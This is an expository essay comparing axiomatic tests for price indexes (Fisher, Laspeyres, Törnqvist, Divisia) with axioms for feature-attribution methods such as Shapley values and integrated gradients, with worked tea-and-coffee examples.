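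Many statistical offices use different formulas at different levels. *Motivating the Jevons and Laspeyres indices*, from the same notes, explains that they tend to use geometric means within narrow groups of products, where they need to chain price changes, and arithmetic indexes to combine the groups, where they need to adjust spending totals for inflation. Balk has another uniqueness theorem for the upper level, which shows that only the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes satisfy the basic axioms and the product test and also give the same result whether calculated in stages or all at once.

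### Using more than two periods

All these theorems concern formulas that use data from only the two periods being compared. Multilateral indexes use data from many periods, and Diewert (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, considers them necessary for scanner data, the sales records that shops collect at the till. The usual formulas suffer from chain drift on such data, and many products are on sale in only one of the two periods.

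One multilateral method, which Corrado Gini proposed in 1931, compares two periods by every available route and takes the geometric mean. With three periods and the Fisher index, the comparison of periods 0 and 2 averages the direct result, which counts twice, with the result through period 1:

(1 × 1 × 0.964)^(1/3) = 0.988

The same method gives 1.406 from period 0 to 1 and 0.703 from period 1 to 2, and these do multiply to 0.988. Circularity holds, but the identity test fails because the index between periods 0 and 2 is not 1, even though their prices are the same. Adding the data for period 2 also changed the index from period 0 to 1, which was 1.389 before, and adding period 3 would change it again. Walsh raised this objection to multilateral methods in 1901, asking how present price changes could affect a comparison between two years long past.

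## Who decides which tests count?

No price index passes every desirable test, so anyone who recommends a formula must also decide which tests it may fail. Supporters of an attribution method make the same kind of decision when they choose a list of axioms. Economists have argued over their lists of tests for more than a century, and which formula came out best has depended on the list.

### Three lists, three winners

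Diewert gives 20 tests for a price index that depends on the prices and quantities of two periods. Some apply to the implied quantity index, which is the change in total spending divided by the price index. Quantity reversal requires the price index to stay the same if the two periods swap quantities. Price reversal requires the implied quantity index to stay the same if the periods swap prices.

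| Kind of test | Requirements | Indexes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (2) | The index is positive and changes continuously | None |
| Constant prices or quantities (2) | Identity; fixed basket (if quantities do not change, the index equals the change in the basket's cost) | Törnqvist fails fixed basket |
| Scale (4) | Doubling all later prices doubles the index; doubling all earlier prices halves it; doubling all quantities in either period leaves it unchanged | None |
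| Symmetry (5) | The order of the goods and their units do not matter; time, quantity and price reversal | Laspeyres and Paasche fail all three reversals; Törnqvist fails quantity and price reversal; Walsh fails price reversal |
| Bounds (3) | The index lies between the smallest and largest price ratios; the implied quantity index lies between the smallest and largest quantity ratios; the index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche | Törnqvist fails the last two; Walsh fails the last |
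| Direction (4) | The index rises with later prices and falls with earlier ones; the implied quantity index does the same for quantities | Törnqvist fails all four; Walsh fails the two for quantities |

Only the Fisher index passes all 20. Laspeyres and Paasche fail three each, Walsh fails four and Törnqvist fails nine.

Diewert then rewrites the index as a function of prices and the amount spent on each good. This loses no information, because spending divided by price gives the quantity. He lists 17 tests for an index in this form. Fourteen have counterparts on the first list, and three are new:

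- Transitivity: if the spending weights stay fixed, two steps multiply to the direct comparison.
- Own share: if only one price changes, the index depends on that price and on that good's share of spending, not on how people divide the rest of their budget.
- Tiny weights: a price change has no effect if people spend almost nothing on the good.

When there are more than two goods, only the Törnqvist index passes all 17 tests. The Fisher index fails transitivity and the requirement that the two periods' spending weights be interchangeable. The Walsh index also fails two tests, and the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes fail three each.

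The Törnqvist index even gets opposite results on two tests that seem the same, since both require the index to rise when a later price rises. Suppose tea is 1% of spending in period 0, and its price then falls from 1 to 0.01. Coffee stays at 1, and the household buys 1,000 units of tea and 10 of coffee in period 1. The index is 0.309. If tea had fallen only to 0.02 and the household had bought the same quantities, the index would be lower, at 0.266, even though tea costs more. This is because the higher price increases tea's share of spending, which gives more weight to the fall in its price. But if the amounts spent stay the same instead of the quantities, the index rises to 0.369. Törnqvist therefore fails the test on the first list, but passes the one on the second.

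A third list covers the case where a statistical office has only one basket, perhaps from a survey of an earlier year. Twelve of the 20 tests still make sense, and Diewert adds circularity. Many formulas pass these 13 tests, so he brings back the fixed-basket test. Only the Lowe index then remains, because with a single basket that test is the Lowe formula itself.

Diewert prefers the Fisher index but says that opinions can differ on which axioms to use. In 1995, Balk had already judged the axiomatic case for the Fisher index to be inconclusive.

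### Four tests that already give the Fisher index

Positivity and the three reversal tests are enough to determine the Fisher index. Price reversal states that

(p¹·q¹/p⁰·q⁰) / P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹) = (p⁰·q¹/p¹·q⁰) / P(p¹, p⁰, q⁰, q¹)

Moving both indexes to one side gives

P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹) / P(p¹, p⁰, q⁰, q¹) = (p¹·q⁰/p⁰·q⁰) × (p¹·q¹/p⁰·q¹)

The right-hand side is the Laspeyres index times the Paasche index. By quantity reversal, we can swap the baskets in the denominator on the left, which turns it into P(p¹, p⁰, q¹, q⁰). By time reversal, this equals 1/P(p⁰, p¹, q⁰, q¹). The left-hand side is therefore P², and since P is positive,

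P = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

The proof doesn't use the other 16 tests. Any formula that passes these four is the Fisher index, which also passes the rest. The score of 20 out of 20 therefore provides much less independent support than it seems to.

The proof also shows how close the four tests are to the formula. Rearranging price reversal gives the product of Laspeyres and Paasche, and the other two reversals only turn the left-hand side into a square. Without price reversal, the Walsh index would also pass. For tea and coffee, its implied quantity index changes from 0.649 to 0.647 when the two periods swap prices, which price reversal forbids. Few people would have an opinion about this difference before learning which formula it rules out. The theorem is still useful to anyone who finds symmetries easier to judge than formulas, but someone who doubts the Fisher index can just as reasonably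 doubt price reversal.

### Disputes over single tests

Factor reversal can replace price reversal in the proof, but it is also controversial. Its defenders argue that if a formula measures prices well, the same formula with prices and quantities swapped should measure quantities well, and the two results should multiply to the change in spending. Diewert accepts the first half of this argument but not the second, because two good measures need not multiply to exactly that change. Von der Lippe (2015) goes further in *Bortkiewicz on Chain Indices and Irving Fisher's Reversal Tests*. He objects to treating prices and quantities alike at all, since a litre of milk plus a litre of petrol is not a meaningful quantity. He sees one reasonable argument for the test, that a statistical office could use one formula both to report inflation and to remove it from spending totals. But the office can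 also use two formulas, since the Laspeyres price index of 1.5 times the Paasche quantity index of 0.6 gives the correct spending ratio of 0.9.

The argument for the quantity and price reversal tests is that neither period deserves more influence than the other. But people choose quantities in response to prices. The household bought only 4 units of tea because tea had become expensive, so swapping the baskets pairs each period's prices with quantities chosen at the other period's prices. Diewert notes that this conflicts with the economic approach to index numbers and calls both tests controversial.

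Time reversal has broader support. Diewert considers failing it a "severe limitation" of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. But von der Lippe has revived three objections to the test from Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, a statistician who criticised Irving Fisher's work in German articles in the 1920s.

His first objection was that the test is purely formal, because Irving Fisher's square-root repair makes any formula pass, however senseless. Suppose an index is the later price of tea plus 5, and tea costs 1 in period 0 and 2 in period 1. The index is 7 from period 0 to 1 and 6 from period 1 to 0. The repaired index is √(7/6) = 1.08, which passes time reversal. A similar repair for factor reversal raises it to 1.12, and the result passes the two tests Fisher gave most weight. Passing is therefore weak evidence for a formula, though failing may still count against it.

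Bortkiewicz also saw no reason to reverse the quantities at the same time as the prices. With the basket fixed at 10 and 10, the Laspeyres index is 1.5 forwards and 0.667 backwards, which multiply to 1. Von der Lippe finds this two-step argument unconvincing, but he agrees with the third objection, that the test depends on misleading analogies. A single price satisfies time reversal, but that doesn't mean a summary of many prices should. Fairness between periods matters only if the periods are alike in the relevant respects.

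Von der Lippe also argues that reversal makes sense for comparing France with Austria but not 1900 with 1980, because time has a direction. This seems weaker, since reversing a comparison doesn't reverse time, and a historian can sensibly ask how cheap 1900 was by the standards of 1980. His point that the two periods have different roles is better. When the periods are swapped, the Laspeyres index uses a different basket, so the two answers need not be reciprocals. Someone who has promised a pensioner the earlier basket needs the Laspeyres figure of 1.5, whether or not the index passes the time reversal test. Time reversal is a natural requirement only for someone who wants a summary that favours neither basket.

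Bortkiewicz and Fisher also disagreed about which tests mattered most. Bortkiewicz constructed an example in which the prices of two goods both triple over two steps, but chaining the Fisher index gives 2.215 instead of 3. He considered this failure of proportionality far worse than a failure of time reversal. Fisher knew that chained indexes could fail in this way but still gave priority to his reversal tests.

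### A matter of taste

A recent disagreement concerns what to do when many formulas pass the tests. Christopher O'Donnell, who works on measuring productivity, calls a quantity index "proper" if it is a ratio Q(q¹)/Q(q⁰), where Q must never be negative, must never fall when a quantity rises, and must double when all quantities double. Every proper index passes O'Donnell's six axioms, which include circularity and time reversal. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, calls these axioms very reasonable but points out that they don't determine Q. O'Donnell advises that the choice "is generally a matter of taste".

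Diewert replies with a story about a prime minister who asks the chief statistician to change the weights to lower the latest inflation figure. The statistician can refuse only by pointing to a criterion that people generally accept, because if the weights were a matter of taste, the prime minister's choice would be as valid as anyone else's.

One of O'Donnell's practical suggestions is to value quantities at average prices over all periods. For tea and coffee, the average prices are 1.5 and 1, and the quantity index is 16/25 = 0.64. If a currency reform multiplies all period 1 prices by 100, the average prices become 100.5 and 50.5, and the index falls to 0.60, although the household bought the same things. This change violates one of the seven tests that Diewert uses for comparisons of many periods. O'Donnell's axioms do not cover the problem, because they treat the average prices as fixed.

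O'Donnell in turn criticises chained and multilateral indexes built from the Fisher formula. Diewert agrees that they fail the identity test for quantities, since the quantity index can change between two periods in which people bought exactly the same things. He prefers a method that links periods with similar prices or quantities and uses the Fisher index for each link. In 2023 he wrote that this method was guaranteed to be free of chain drift, but he now calls that claim too strong. Although the method passes all seven of his tests, it may choose links that produce drift if some products often go on sale while others with steady trends account for most of the spending.

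### Completeness, linearity and symmetry for features

Shapley's axioms concern how to divide a payoff among players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that this problem doesn't match what people use explanations for. They also note that the Shapley value is unique only if every axiom is kept, so each axiom needs its own justification when applied to features.

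Completeness ensures that the players in a game receive the whole payoff, but people who only want to rank a model's features don't need the scores to have a particular total. The Banzhaf value drops completeness. It averages a feature's contribution over all groups of the other features, weighting each group equally. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, each feature raises the output only if the other two are already present, which happens in one group of four. The Banzhaf scores are therefore ¼ each and add up to ¾. If the model instead outputs 1 when at least two of the three features are present, the scores are ½ each and add up to 1½.

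These totals have no direct meaning, but the scores are the coefficients of the linear model that best fits the game by least squares, with every group counted equally. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which the Banzhaf value and similar methods often worked better than the Shapley value. Someone who has to explain the size of an insurance premium would still have good reason to keep completeness.

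Linearity has a practical advantage. If a model is the sum of hundreds of decision trees, a program can explain each tree separately and add the scores. Li and colleagues accept this advantage but say it is unclear whether linearity is necessary. Kumar and colleagues had also raised this doubt.

The *egalitarian least core* drops linearity and keeps completeness. It chooses the scores with the smallest sum of squares among those that give every group at least what it could earn alone, or come as close to this as possible. In the earlier game where player 1 earns 3 alone, player 2 earns 2 alone and both earn 9 together, it gives each player 4.5, while the Shapley value gives 5 and 4. Applied separately to the three simple games that make up this one, it gives (3, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), which add up to (5, 4), so it isn't linear. Its original justification is that a group with too small a share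 might leave a joint venture. Features can't leave a model, so this method needs a new justification as much as the Shapley value does.

Li and colleagues compared methods experimentally on 12 datasets. Their own methods, which drop both linearity and completeness, produced the best rankings on eight, the egalitarian least core on two, and linear methods on the other two. These results depend on how they measured the quality of a ranking.

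Researchers still use axioms to reject methods. One candidate method minimised the sum of the additive fit's absolute errors. In one game, it gave a score of 0 to a player who added exactly 1 to every group. That score is hard to justify for any use, so the axiom it broke seems worth keeping.

The effects of symmetry depend on what counts as a separate feature, though it seems the safest of the three because it gives the same score to features that play the same role. Suppose that knowing feature A or B alone leaves a model's average output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 12. Each gets a Shapley value of 6. Then add a column C that is an exact copy of B. The conditional game fills in absent features using what the present ones reveal, so C can stand in for B. The scores become 8 for A and 2 each for B and C. A now appears four times as important as B, although the model's outputs are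 the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits could disagree for this reason if B is a protected characteristic and only one audit includes its copy.

One response is to drop symmetry and average only over orders that respect a known precedence, such as causes before effects. Kumar and colleagues write that the original scores return if we know that C is an effect of B. This is true if C must come after both A and B, but if C only has to come after B and the remaining orders are weighted equally, the scores are (8, 4, 0).

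Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) generalise this approach in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*. They let the user draw a graph showing which players must come before which, and also give each player a weight that makes it tend to join later. They argue that symmetry is inappropriate when, for example, some training data is copied from other data, because the copy would get credit that belongs to the original.

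The user's assumptions can then change the scores considerably. If A must come before B in the original two-feature game, B gets all 12 and A gets nothing, even though the model needs both. Lee and colleagues tested their method on a network that predicts from 12 features whether someone earns more than $50,000. The attributions differed noticeably between a simple two-layer graph and a more detailed one that included relations suggested by an AI system. When Lee and colleagues added or removed one arrow at a time, most changes shifted the attributions by less than 5%, but a few shifted them much more. They consider this sensitivity appropriate because the graph carries real information, and they provide tools for finding the arrows that matter. Kumar and colleagues consider the dependence on prior knowledge a serious limitation of such methods.

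The weights are harder to reconcile with faithfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest using them to reflect trust or legal risk, which may be reasonable when dividing payments among data suppliers. But if a feature's score changes because the user trusts its source less, the change does not reflect how the model works.

Other critics replace the usual axioms with a different test. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of input values that guarantees the output. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has a high income and no guarantor. The high income guarantees approval, so the lack of a guarantor is irrelevant. But if the baseline treats all four combinations as equally likely, the missing guarantor still gets a Shapley value of −⅛, while income gets ⅜. The paper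 proves that irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the whole approach "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the problem arises because Shapley values consider every possible group of features, which is acceptable in game theory but not in explanation.

That verdict is too broad. Lacking a guarantor does make approval less likely across the four combinations, and the score of −⅛ reflects this. However, it would be wrong to tell this applicant that finding a guarantor would help. The relevance test is the right one for a user who wants to know which facts were enough for approval, but not every attribution has to pass it.

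### What a count of passed tests means

Laspeyres passes 17 of Diewert's 20 tests, Walsh 16 and Törnqvist 11. Diewert notes that Laspeyres and Paasche come second if every test is equally important, but that both fail time reversal, which he considers essential.

The count also depends on how the list divides its requirements. If the four direction tests were treated as one test with four parts, Törnqvist would fail six tests instead of nine, and Walsh three instead of four. A supporter of some formula could improve its score by adding several tests that follow from a property it already has, without giving any new reason to use it.

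Counting failures also treats small and large ones alike. If the household buys 10 units each of tea and coffee in both periods, the fixed-basket test requires an index of 1.5. Törnqvist gives 1.498 and fails. Laspeyres fails time reversal by much more, since its forward and backward indexes multiply to 1.167 instead of 1. Diewert acknowledges in a footnote that with ordinary data and smooth trends, Törnqvist is so close to Fisher that it nearly passes all 20 tests.

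A single serious failure can be a good reason to reject a formula, such as an index that depends on whether a shop sells tea singly or in packs of ten. The number of tests a formula passes is much less informative, because it depends on who chose the tests.

### Tests that came after the formula

The identity and time reversal tests are older than the Fisher formula, which Arthur Bowley appears to have been the first to suggest, in 1899. The other two reversal tests in the uniqueness proof came much later. Funke and Voeller introduced quantity reversal in 1978, and Diewert himself proposed price reversal in 1992, seventy years after Irving Fisher's book.

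The own-share test on the list of 17 has a similar history. Without it, Diewert's list could not distinguish the Törnqvist index from a geometric index that Walsh had suggested, so Diewert added tests until only one formula remained. In the tea and coffee example, the two indexes are 1.38724 and 1.38716.

Lee and colleagues based their axioms even more directly on their method. They designed the method partly to match one earlier method when all weights are equal and another when the graph has a simple layered form. Two of their axioms state conditions that ensure these matches, and their theorem shows that only their method satisfies the full list. The theorem confirms that the method meets their design goals, but it gives no independent reason to adopt those goals.

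Shapley wrote his axioms in 1953 for players in games, so he couldn't have chosen them to favour SHAP. But that doesn't show that they suit a model's features.

A uniqueness proof is equally valid whether the axioms came before or after the formula. The timing matters when people use the proof as evidence that the formula is good. An axiom chosen to eliminate the last rival supports the remaining formula only if people would accept the axiom without knowing which formula it favours. Timing also matters for preventing manipulation, as in Diewert's story about the prime minister. A lender could run several attribution methods, each with a respectable list of axioms, and report whichever reasons for refusal are least embarrassing. Committing to a method before seeing any scores would prevent this, even if another list of axioms would have been just as defensible.

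## Are price indexes and attributions the same mathematical problem?

Economists and machine-learning researchers argue about axioms in similar ways, and sometimes they use the same formulas. Total spending is a function of prices and quantities, so we can treat it as a model and ask how much each of these features contributed to a change in spending.

### Splitting a change in spending

Suppose the price of a good rises from 2 to 3, and a household cuts its purchases from 10 units to 8. Its spending, V = p × q, rises from 20 to 24. Dividing this increase of 4 between price and quantity is an attribution problem with baseline (2, 10) and input (3, 8).

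In 1920, Bennet proposed multiplying the change in price by the average quantity, and the change in quantity by the average price:

price: (3 − 2) × (10 + 8)/2 = 9

quantity: (8 − 10) × (2 + 3)/2 = −5

Economists call this the Bennet indicator. De Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, describe it as the additive counterpart of the Fisher index.

Baseline Shapley gives the same answer. The price adds 10 if it changes first (20 to 30) and 8 if it changes second (16 to 24), for an average of 9. The quantity subtracts 4 if it changes first and 6 if it changes second, for an average of −5. IG also gives this answer. Along the straight line from (2, 10) to (3, 8), the gradient with respect to price is the quantity, which averages 9, and the gradient with respect to quantity is the price, which averages 2.5. Multiplying these averages by the changes in price and quantity, 1 and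 −2, gives 9 and −5.

Changing the price alone adds 10 and changing the quantity alone subtracts 4, so the interaction between the two changes contributes a further −2. All three formulas split this cross term equally. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) does the same for a foreign stock, whose value in the home currency is its price times the exchange rate. Portfolio analysts usually report the cross term separately. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011), Sun and Sundararajan object that reporting it separately makes the total correct without giving any insight. Sundararajan later helped design IG.

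However, nothing in the spending data favours an equal split. Labour economists have a similar problem when they ask how much of the wage gap between two groups comes from differences in education or experience. The standard method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, can give different answers depending on which group is the reference. The Shapley value averages the two answers, but *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) argues that this doesn't remove the arbitrariness. A researcher would want to know whether an average of 9 came from 10 and 8 or from 30 and −12.

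### From differences to ratios

A price index is a ratio, and logarithms turn ratios into differences. We therefore take the logarithm of spending as the model, and treat the whole list of prices as one player and the whole list of quantities as the other. If the prices change first, they add

ln(p¹·q⁰) − ln(p⁰·q⁰) = ln(Laspeyres)

If they change second, they add

ln(p¹·q¹) − ln(p⁰·q¹) = ln(Paasche)

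The Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ = ½ ln(Laspeyres) + ½ ln(Paasche) = ln √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = ln(Fisher)

In the tea and coffee example, the Shapley value gives prices a score of 0.3284, the logarithm of the Fisher price index (1.389), and quantities a score of −0.4338, the logarithm of the Fisher quantity index. The scores add up to −0.1054, the logarithm of the spending ratio, 0.9. Completeness is therefore the product test in logarithms. Because the Shapley value also treats prices and quantities alike, the Fisher index passes the factor reversal test.

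This identity requires all the prices to form a single player. If the prices of tea and coffee both double, while the household cuts its tea from 10 units to 4 and still buys 10 of coffee, the Fisher index is exactly 2. But when each price is a separate player, the scores for the two prices add up to the logarithm of 2.007, so the resulting index is 2.007 and fails the proportionality test. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to explain the growth of services in 76 economies, reports the sum of three Shapley values for the production system and notes that a single merged player could have a different value.

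IG no longer agrees with the Shapley value in the ratio version. For the logarithm of spending in the original tea and coffee example, IG gives prices a score of 0.348, which corresponds to an index of 1.416 rather than the Shapley value's 1.389.

### Siegel's formula and Shapley's

The Fisher index splits a change between two factors, but many quantities depend on more than two. A country's carbon emissions, for example, depend on emissions per unit of output, production methods, the mix of goods people demand and the size of the economy. De Boer (2008), in *Energy decomposition analysis*, credits Corrado Gini with extending the Fisher index to three factors in 1937 and I. H. Siegel with extending it to any number in 1945.

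Siegel let the factors change one at a time, in every possible order, and took the geometric mean of each factor's effects. Eight years later, Shapley averaged over orders in the same way, but with the arithmetic mean. Taking logarithms turns Siegel's formula into Shapley's. With three factors, Siegel's exponents are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, the same weights that Shapley's formula gives to the four groups a player can join. Siegel also saw that many orders repeat the same comparison. With five factors, the 120 orders give only 16 different comparisons for each factor.

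Energy researchers later rediscovered these results. In 1998, J. W. Sun split each interaction equally among the factors involved, and in 2002 Albrecht and colleagues applied the Shapley value to carbon emissions. Ang, Liu and Chew showed in 2003 that the two methods are equivalent. In 2004, Ang, Liu and Chung derived the ratio version from Shapley's formula and called it the generalized Fisher index, noting that Siegel had reached it by a different route. De Boer replied in *Generalized Fisher index or Siegel-Shapley decomposition?* (published in 2009) that Siegel and Shapley had used the same reasoning, and proposed the name "Siegel-Shapley decomposition".

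De Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, matches the names that the two fields use:

| Type of split | Name in energy studies | Name in index-number theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Structural decomposition analysis (SDA), or generalized Fisher | Fisher index |
| Difference | SDA, or Sun-Shapley | Bennet indicator |
| Ratio | LMDI-I | Montgomery-Vartia index |
| Difference | LMDI-I | Montgomery indicator |
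| Ratio | LMDI-II | Sato-Vartia index |
| Difference | LMDI-II | Additive Sato-Vartia indicator |

The first two rows are Shapley values. LMDI stands for logarithmic mean Divisia index, and the methods with this name use a different average, the logarithmic mean:

L(a, b) = (a − b)/ln(a/b)

The Montgomery indicator multiplies the logarithmic mean of old and new spending by the logarithm of each factor's new-to-old ratio. When spending rises from 20 to 24, the logarithmic mean is 21.94. The price contribution is 21.94 × ln(3/2) = 8.90, and the quantity contribution is 21.94 × ln(8/10) = −4.90. These also add up to 4, so completeness doesn't determine the split even for a single good.

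### Where the axioms leave one method

Sun and Sundararajan proved exactly when a set of axioms selects the Bennet split. Besides completeness, additivity and affine scale invariance, they require:

- Local dummy axiom: a feature that has no effect anywhere between the baseline and the input gets zero.
- Conditional nonnegativity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature from its baseline value never gives it a negative score.
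- Anonymity: relabelling the features doesn't change their scores.

Their theorem covers functions that are the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. A multilinear function, such as pq or x₁x₂x₃, has no term in which a feature is raised to a power above one. An additive function is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. Completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom already fix the scores for the additive part.

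For the multilinear part, the only methods that satisfy completeness, additivity, the dummy axiom and nonnegativity are weighted averages over the orders in which features can change. The weights could still depend on the baseline and the input. Affine scale invariance makes them the same everywhere, because changing the features' units and zero points can turn any baseline and input into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), provided every feature changes. Anonymity makes the weights equal, which gives baseline Shapley. IG satisfies the same axioms, so it gives the same scores.

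One of their examples is a firm that buys goods abroad. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the foreign price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the cost rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the new values gives scores of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86. The method that the axioms select gives 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

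The Montgomery indicator is also an average over orders. In the earlier example, it gives a weight of about 45% to changing the price first, which produces its price score of 8.90. It violates affine scale invariance because moving the zero point of prices or quantities changes their ratios. Sun and Sundararajan defend this axiom by arguing that some features have no natural zero point. But a price of zero means the good is free, so an economist could reasonably accept the other axioms and reject this one.

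Outside this class of functions, the axioms do not select a single method. Sun and Sundararajan prove that IG and baseline Shapley agree on a function for every baseline and input only if the function is the sum of a multilinear part and an additive part. The two methods give different attributions for x₁²x₂ because x₁ is squared and multiplied by x₂.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients (IG) give the same attributions for spending, but generally not for neural networks. They can differ even on a single ReLU unit. For max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives (1.5, 0.5), while IG gives (1.33, 0.67).

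*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recommends the Shapley value to economists who study nonlinear models. It calls the Shapley value the unique decomposition that satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity. This is correct only if each input is either present or absent, because IG also satisfies these axioms when inputs can take values in between.

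Even for spending, we must first choose the features. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays $1 per click on search ads and $0.01 per click on website ads, and gets 100 clicks from each. Both prices then double, and website clicks rise to 10,000, so spending rises from $101 to $400. If we treat the two kinds of ad separately, prices account for $150.50 of the increase. But the average price per click falls from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents, because most clicks now come from the cheaper ads. If we use the average price as a feature, its score is about −$2,397, even though both prices doubled.

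### The Divisia index and the choice of path

In the 1920s, François Divisia defined a price index for prices and quantities that change continuously. At each moment, the index grows at the average rate of all price changes, weighted by current spending shares:

ln(P) = ∫ Σ sᵢ d ln(pᵢ)

The integral follows prices and quantities along the path they take from one period to the next. The share sᵢ is pᵢqᵢ/V, so sᵢ d ln(pᵢ) equals (qᵢ/V) dpᵢ, and qᵢ/V is the partial derivative of ln(V) with respect to pᵢ. The logarithm of the Divisia index is therefore the total score that a path method gives to prices when the model is the logarithm of spending. IG is the path method that uses a straight line.

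Different paths between the same two periods give different indexes. For tea and coffee, the results are:

| Path | Divisia price index | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prices change first, then quantities | 1.500 | Laspeyres |
| Quantities change first, then prices | 1.286 | Paasche |
| Log prices and spending shares change at constant rates | 1.387 | Törnqvist |
| Prices and quantities change in a straight line | 1.416 | IG |

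The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the results for the first two paths. In 1987, energy researchers introduced a "Divisia index approach" that approximated the integral by averaging the shares at the start and end. De Boer points out that the result was the Törnqvist index.

The Montgomery indicator also follows a path, on which price and quantity each change at a constant percentage rate. This path is a straight line if the features are ln(p) and ln(q). IG therefore splits the increase of 4 into 9 and −5 when the features are p and q, but into 8.90 and −4.90 when they are the logarithms. IG's attributions would also change in a lending model if someone replaced income with its logarithm and adjusted the model to give identical outputs. Baseline Shapley's would not, because it uses only each feature's starting and ending values.

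### A loop that ends where it began

The path also affects the scores when everything returns to its starting point. Let the price and quantity of a good move from (1, 1) to (2, 1), then to (2, 2), and back to (1, 1) in a straight line. The Bennet indicator, baseline Shapley and IG agree on every step:

| Step | Change in spending | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (2, 1) | +1 | +1 | 0 |
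| (2, 1) to (2, 2) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| (2, 2) to (1, 1) | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Added up step by step, the price changes lowered spending by 0.5 and the quantity changes raised it by 0.5, although both price and quantity ended where they began. The price rose when the household was buying 1 unit and fell when it was buying 1.5 units on average, so the fall changed spending by more than the rise did. Comparing only the start and end would give both features zero.

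*Aspects of Integrability of Differential Systems and Fields* (2015) gives the general rule that an integral between two points does not depend on the path if the integral around every closed loop is zero. Total spending meets this condition, which is why every path method satisfies completeness, but the separate scores for price and quantity do not. Sun and Sundararajan show that the gap between two paths' scores for a feature equals the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area the paths enclose. This derivative measures how much one feature changes the effect of the other. For p × q it is 1 everywhere, so the gap is the area of the triangle, 0.5.

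With two features, there are three possibilities:

- If the mixed derivative is zero, the features don't interact and every path gives the same scores.
- If it is constant but not zero, IG and baseline Shapley agree, but other paths can give different scores.
- If it varies, even IG and baseline Shapley disagree for some baselines and inputs.

A version of the circularity test for attributions would require the scores for two successive steps to add up to the scores for the direct comparison. A complete method that gives zero to unchanged features can pass this test only if the features don't interact. In the example with spending of 20 and 24, such a method would give the price a score of 10 going through (3, 10) but 8 going through (2, 8), and the direct comparison can't match both. A bank that explained changes in a customer's credit score month by month and added up the results could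 get different reasons from one that compared only the first and last months.

With only one good, the Divisia index is the ratio of the two prices, so it returns to 1 after any loop. With two goods it can drift, as chained indexes do. For example, the price of tea might double while a household buys 10 units, then return to its old level after the household has cut its purchases to 4. The index then ends at 1.167, even if the household goes back to buying 10 units and the price and quantity of coffee never change.

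Economists can rule out this drift by making assumptions about how households behave. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) explains that the Divisia index equals an index based on the cost of living if doubling all quantities doubles the household's utility. Spending shares then depend only on prices, and the index depends only on the prices at the two ends. The household in the loop doesn't behave this way. It spends two-thirds of its budget on tea at one point and 44% at another, even though prices are the same. There is no similar theory of how a neural network's features must move together.

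### How much did each good contribute?

Users of a price index often want to know which goods caused it to rise. Diewert writes the problem as

P − 1 = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ¹/pᵢ⁰ − 1)

where each term is one good's contribution to the percentage change. The weights wᵢ may depend on all the prices and quantities, so they need not be unique. Diewert cites four papers that derive decompositions of this kind for the Fisher index alone.

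One approach uses the gradient of the index at the point where no price has changed. For the Fisher index, the weights are each good's average spending share over the two periods. Suppose the price of tea rises from 1 to 2 and the price of coffee from 1 to 1.5, while the household cuts its tea purchases from 10 units to 4 and keeps buying 10 units of coffee. The Fisher index rises by 69.6%. The gradient method attributes 42.4 percentage points to tea and 28.8 to coffee, a total of 71.2, which is 1.6 points too many. Diewert suggests either reporting this gap as a statistical discrepancy or dividing it among the goods. Baseline Shapley gives 39.1 points to tea and 30.5 to coffee, which add up to 69.6.

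European inflation figures raise a similar problem because statistical offices change the basket every December. If prices rise by 2% from June to December and by another 3% from December to the following June, the annual rate is 1.02 × 1.03 − 1 = 5.06%. Eurostat and the OECD attribute 2 points to the first period and 1.02 × 3 = 3.06 to the second. Balk saw "a whiff of double-counting" in this, because the earlier inflation increases the later contribution. Multiplying the first period's 2 points by 1.03 instead gives 2.06 and 3, which is equally plausible.

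Diewert recommends averaging equally plausible estimates of each factor's contribution. For a product of two factors that moves from 1 × 1 to 1.02 × 1.03, this gives contributions of 2.03 and 3.03 percentage points, the same result as both the Bennet indicator and the Shapley value. But he prefers another decomposition that has a separate term for the change of basket, and he concludes that there is no unambiguously best solution.

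### Identities and resemblances

| In price measurement | In feature attribution | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Bennet indicator | Baseline Shapley and IG for spending | Identity |
| Fisher index | Baseline Shapley for log spending, with all prices as one player | Identity, after taking logarithms |
| Siegel's formula for n factors | Shapley value with n players | Identity, after taking logarithms |
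| Divisia index | Path method for log spending | Identity, if the path is the same |
| Choice of base period | Choice of baseline | Resemblance |
| Conflicts between index tests | Theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues | Resemblance |

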